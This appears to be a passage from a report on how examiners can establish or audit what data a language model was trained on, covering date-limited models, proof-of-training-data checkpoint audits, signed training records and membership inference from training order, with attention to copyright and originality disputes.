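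Summaries, translations and imitations cause the same problem, and a search for the original's sentences may miss all of them. A model that has never trained on a critic's essay about *Hamlet* can still learn its argument from a review. Under Cohen's definition, scrubbing the essay would mean removing everything that stems from it, but no developer has a list of that material.

A model can also learn from another model's output. Suppose a developer trains model A on a novel, then uses stories written by A to train model B. B's training data doesn't contain the novel, but some of the stories may include passages or plots that A reproduced from it. A complete list of B's training documents would show only that the stories came from A. To find out what B could have learned from them, an examiner also needs A's training record and the records of any models that A learned from.

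Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by LLMs, mainly because nobody has settled whether people may release it under an open licence. Avoiding such text is fairly easy with datasets labelled as synthetic, but much harder with web pages, whose authors may have used a chatbot without mentioning it.

### Models with a cut-off date

Training data that ends before a work was written contains neither the work nor any summary, quotation or imitation of it. Economists have built several models with such cut-offs to test financial forecasts, because a model trained on accounts of a market crash can't be fairly tested on predicting it. For example, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents chat models with fixed, public weights, each with a clearly defined cut-off date.

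*DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens from before its cut-off. The instructions that taught the models to answer questions could also have introduced knowledge from after the cut-off, so the developers prepared a separate set for each year.

A check for leaks measured how well each model predicted text from different periods, and found a clear reversal at each model's cut-off date. When asked about Claude Code, which came out in February 2025, the 2024 model made up a wrong answer.

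Such checks can detect a large leak but not a single misdated document. If one page in a million is from after the cut-off, it will hardly affect the average, but it may contain the proof the examiner is worried about. Asking the model directly about that proof would be a better test, though not a conclusive one.

Old books carry a similar risk, because their digital copies are recent and can include modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern editor's introduction could get into the data the same way and explain a discovery made a century after the book was written.

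A date-limited model could also serve as a control, like the engineer in NEC v. Intel who had seen neither company's microcode. If it wrote a program or proof very similar to a later one, that would show that such a resemblance can arise without copying. Its failure to do so would be only weak evidence of copying, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters is much less capable than the models whose originality is in dispute.

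### Proving which data produced a model

So far, the examiner has had to trust the developer's statement about what the training data was. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for an auditor to check it, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. The auditor then takes these steps:

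1. She checks that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
2. She hashes the data, together with a number the developer chose, to get a random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the model should have received the data.
3. She checks that training began from those weights.
4. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, she tests about 1% of the documents to see whether the model had just learned them. She also looks for unusually large changes in the weights.
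5. She retrains any suspicious segments, plus a few chosen at random, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The second step makes it hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the same model. Changing a single letter in one document changes the hash, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. Without the third step, a developer could start from a model already trained on something else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raised this concern about a proposed public data trust, whose users might train on a private collection before training on the trust's data.

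The fourth step relies on the fact that a model predicts a document best just after training on it. The auditor measures memorization with

M(d, W) = average loss on documents held out of training − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts a document. If the average loss on held-out documents is 3.2 and the loss on document d is 3.0, then M is 0.2. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and fall slowly after that. If a developer joins two different training runs together or makes up checkpoints in between, this pattern breaks.

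Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The method caught all the attacks known from earlier research, and could also detect segments from which a developer had secretly left out some of the data. With a 1% sample, the new tests took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

The method is much weaker at detecting undeclared additions, which are the ones that matter for originality. The auditor can't test whether the model has learned a document she doesn't know about, so she has to rely on the size of the weight changes and on retraining. A developer can keep the size of the weight changes as expected by leaving out as much declared data as he adds. Retraining never gives exactly the same weights, because of small variations in the hardware, so the auditor has to allow some difference, and the effect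 of a small addition can fall within it.

The smallest addition in the reported experiments was 5% of one segment, and retraining detected it. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million tokens, or about 180 novels of 100,000 words. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't yet address small additions and so can't detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

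### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software that records training in much finer detail. For every update to the weights, the software stores a fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the data. It signs the entries and links them in a chain. During training, it also repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks that each gives the recorded result. The developer learns which updates the software will repeat only after committing to their results.

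Recording was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Full cryptographic proofs of training are far slower. One cited system needs almost a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

An outsider can use the record to check whether a text was in the training data. If a developer secretly adds data in k updates and only rerunning updates can expose it, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 1% for one update, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A whole novel would fit into one of the GPT-2 updates in the earlier experiments, so a developer who added it once would probably go undetected. However, models are more likely to memorize a book they have trained on many times, and spreading those repetitions over many updates makes detection more likely. The developer also can't keep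 restarting until the check misses the added data, because an abandoned run counts as a failure.

Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the training program, since a developer could otherwise hide a book in it. The auditor needs the starting weights because the developer could hide a book there too.

The practical version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or change it unnoticed. Their mathematical proofs assume a more secure but slower arrangement. A developer with a strong motive to cheat might well attack the scrambled program, much as Horshack got Nikon's camera to sign a false picture.

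The record identifies texts by hashing every run of a fixed number of tokens. An outsider can therefore establish that no run of that length from a novel was in the declared data, but this check would miss a translation or plot summary, which would have different tokens. Even if the record were perfect, showing that a model had no exposure to a work would also require a search for derivatives of it.

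### Testing a finished model from outside

Without a training record, an examiner can try to tell from a model's responses whether a particular text was in its training data, which is called membership inference. Usually the examiner checks whether the model predicts the text better than similar texts it can't have trained on. It is hard to find texts that are similar enough, and without them the model may predict the suspected text better simply because that text is easier to predict.

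*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using the order of the training data. Models tend to predict recent training documents better than earlier ones, much as a palimpsest, a parchment scraped and reused, shows its new text more clearly than the traces of the old. Developers usually shuffle their data, so there is no other reason for a model to predict the later documents better, and one that does almost certainly comes from a training run that used that order.

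The correlation between a document's position in the training order and how well the model predicts it was tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With n documents, chance produces correlations of about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 therefore can't be distinguished from chance with 10,000 documents, but it is ten times the chance level with a million. This means the method can't show whether one particular book was in the training data. It also requires the developer, or someone else who has the data in its original order, to run the test or share at least part of that order.

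The method can show that one model descends from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. Descent matters for indirect exposure because anything the original model trained on also counts as exposure for its descendants. However, the tested descendants all started from the original's weights, so the results don't show whether the method would recognise a model that had only learned from another model's replies.

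The test also exposed an apparent mistake in a published training record. According to its documentation, a widely used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. But the model's memorization of documents followed their order in the version that still had duplicates, and a match that strong would arise by chance with a probability of about 10^−60. Researchers had been using the model to study how training works, and anyone who relied on its documentation to calculate how often a passage appeared in training would probably have got the wrong answer.
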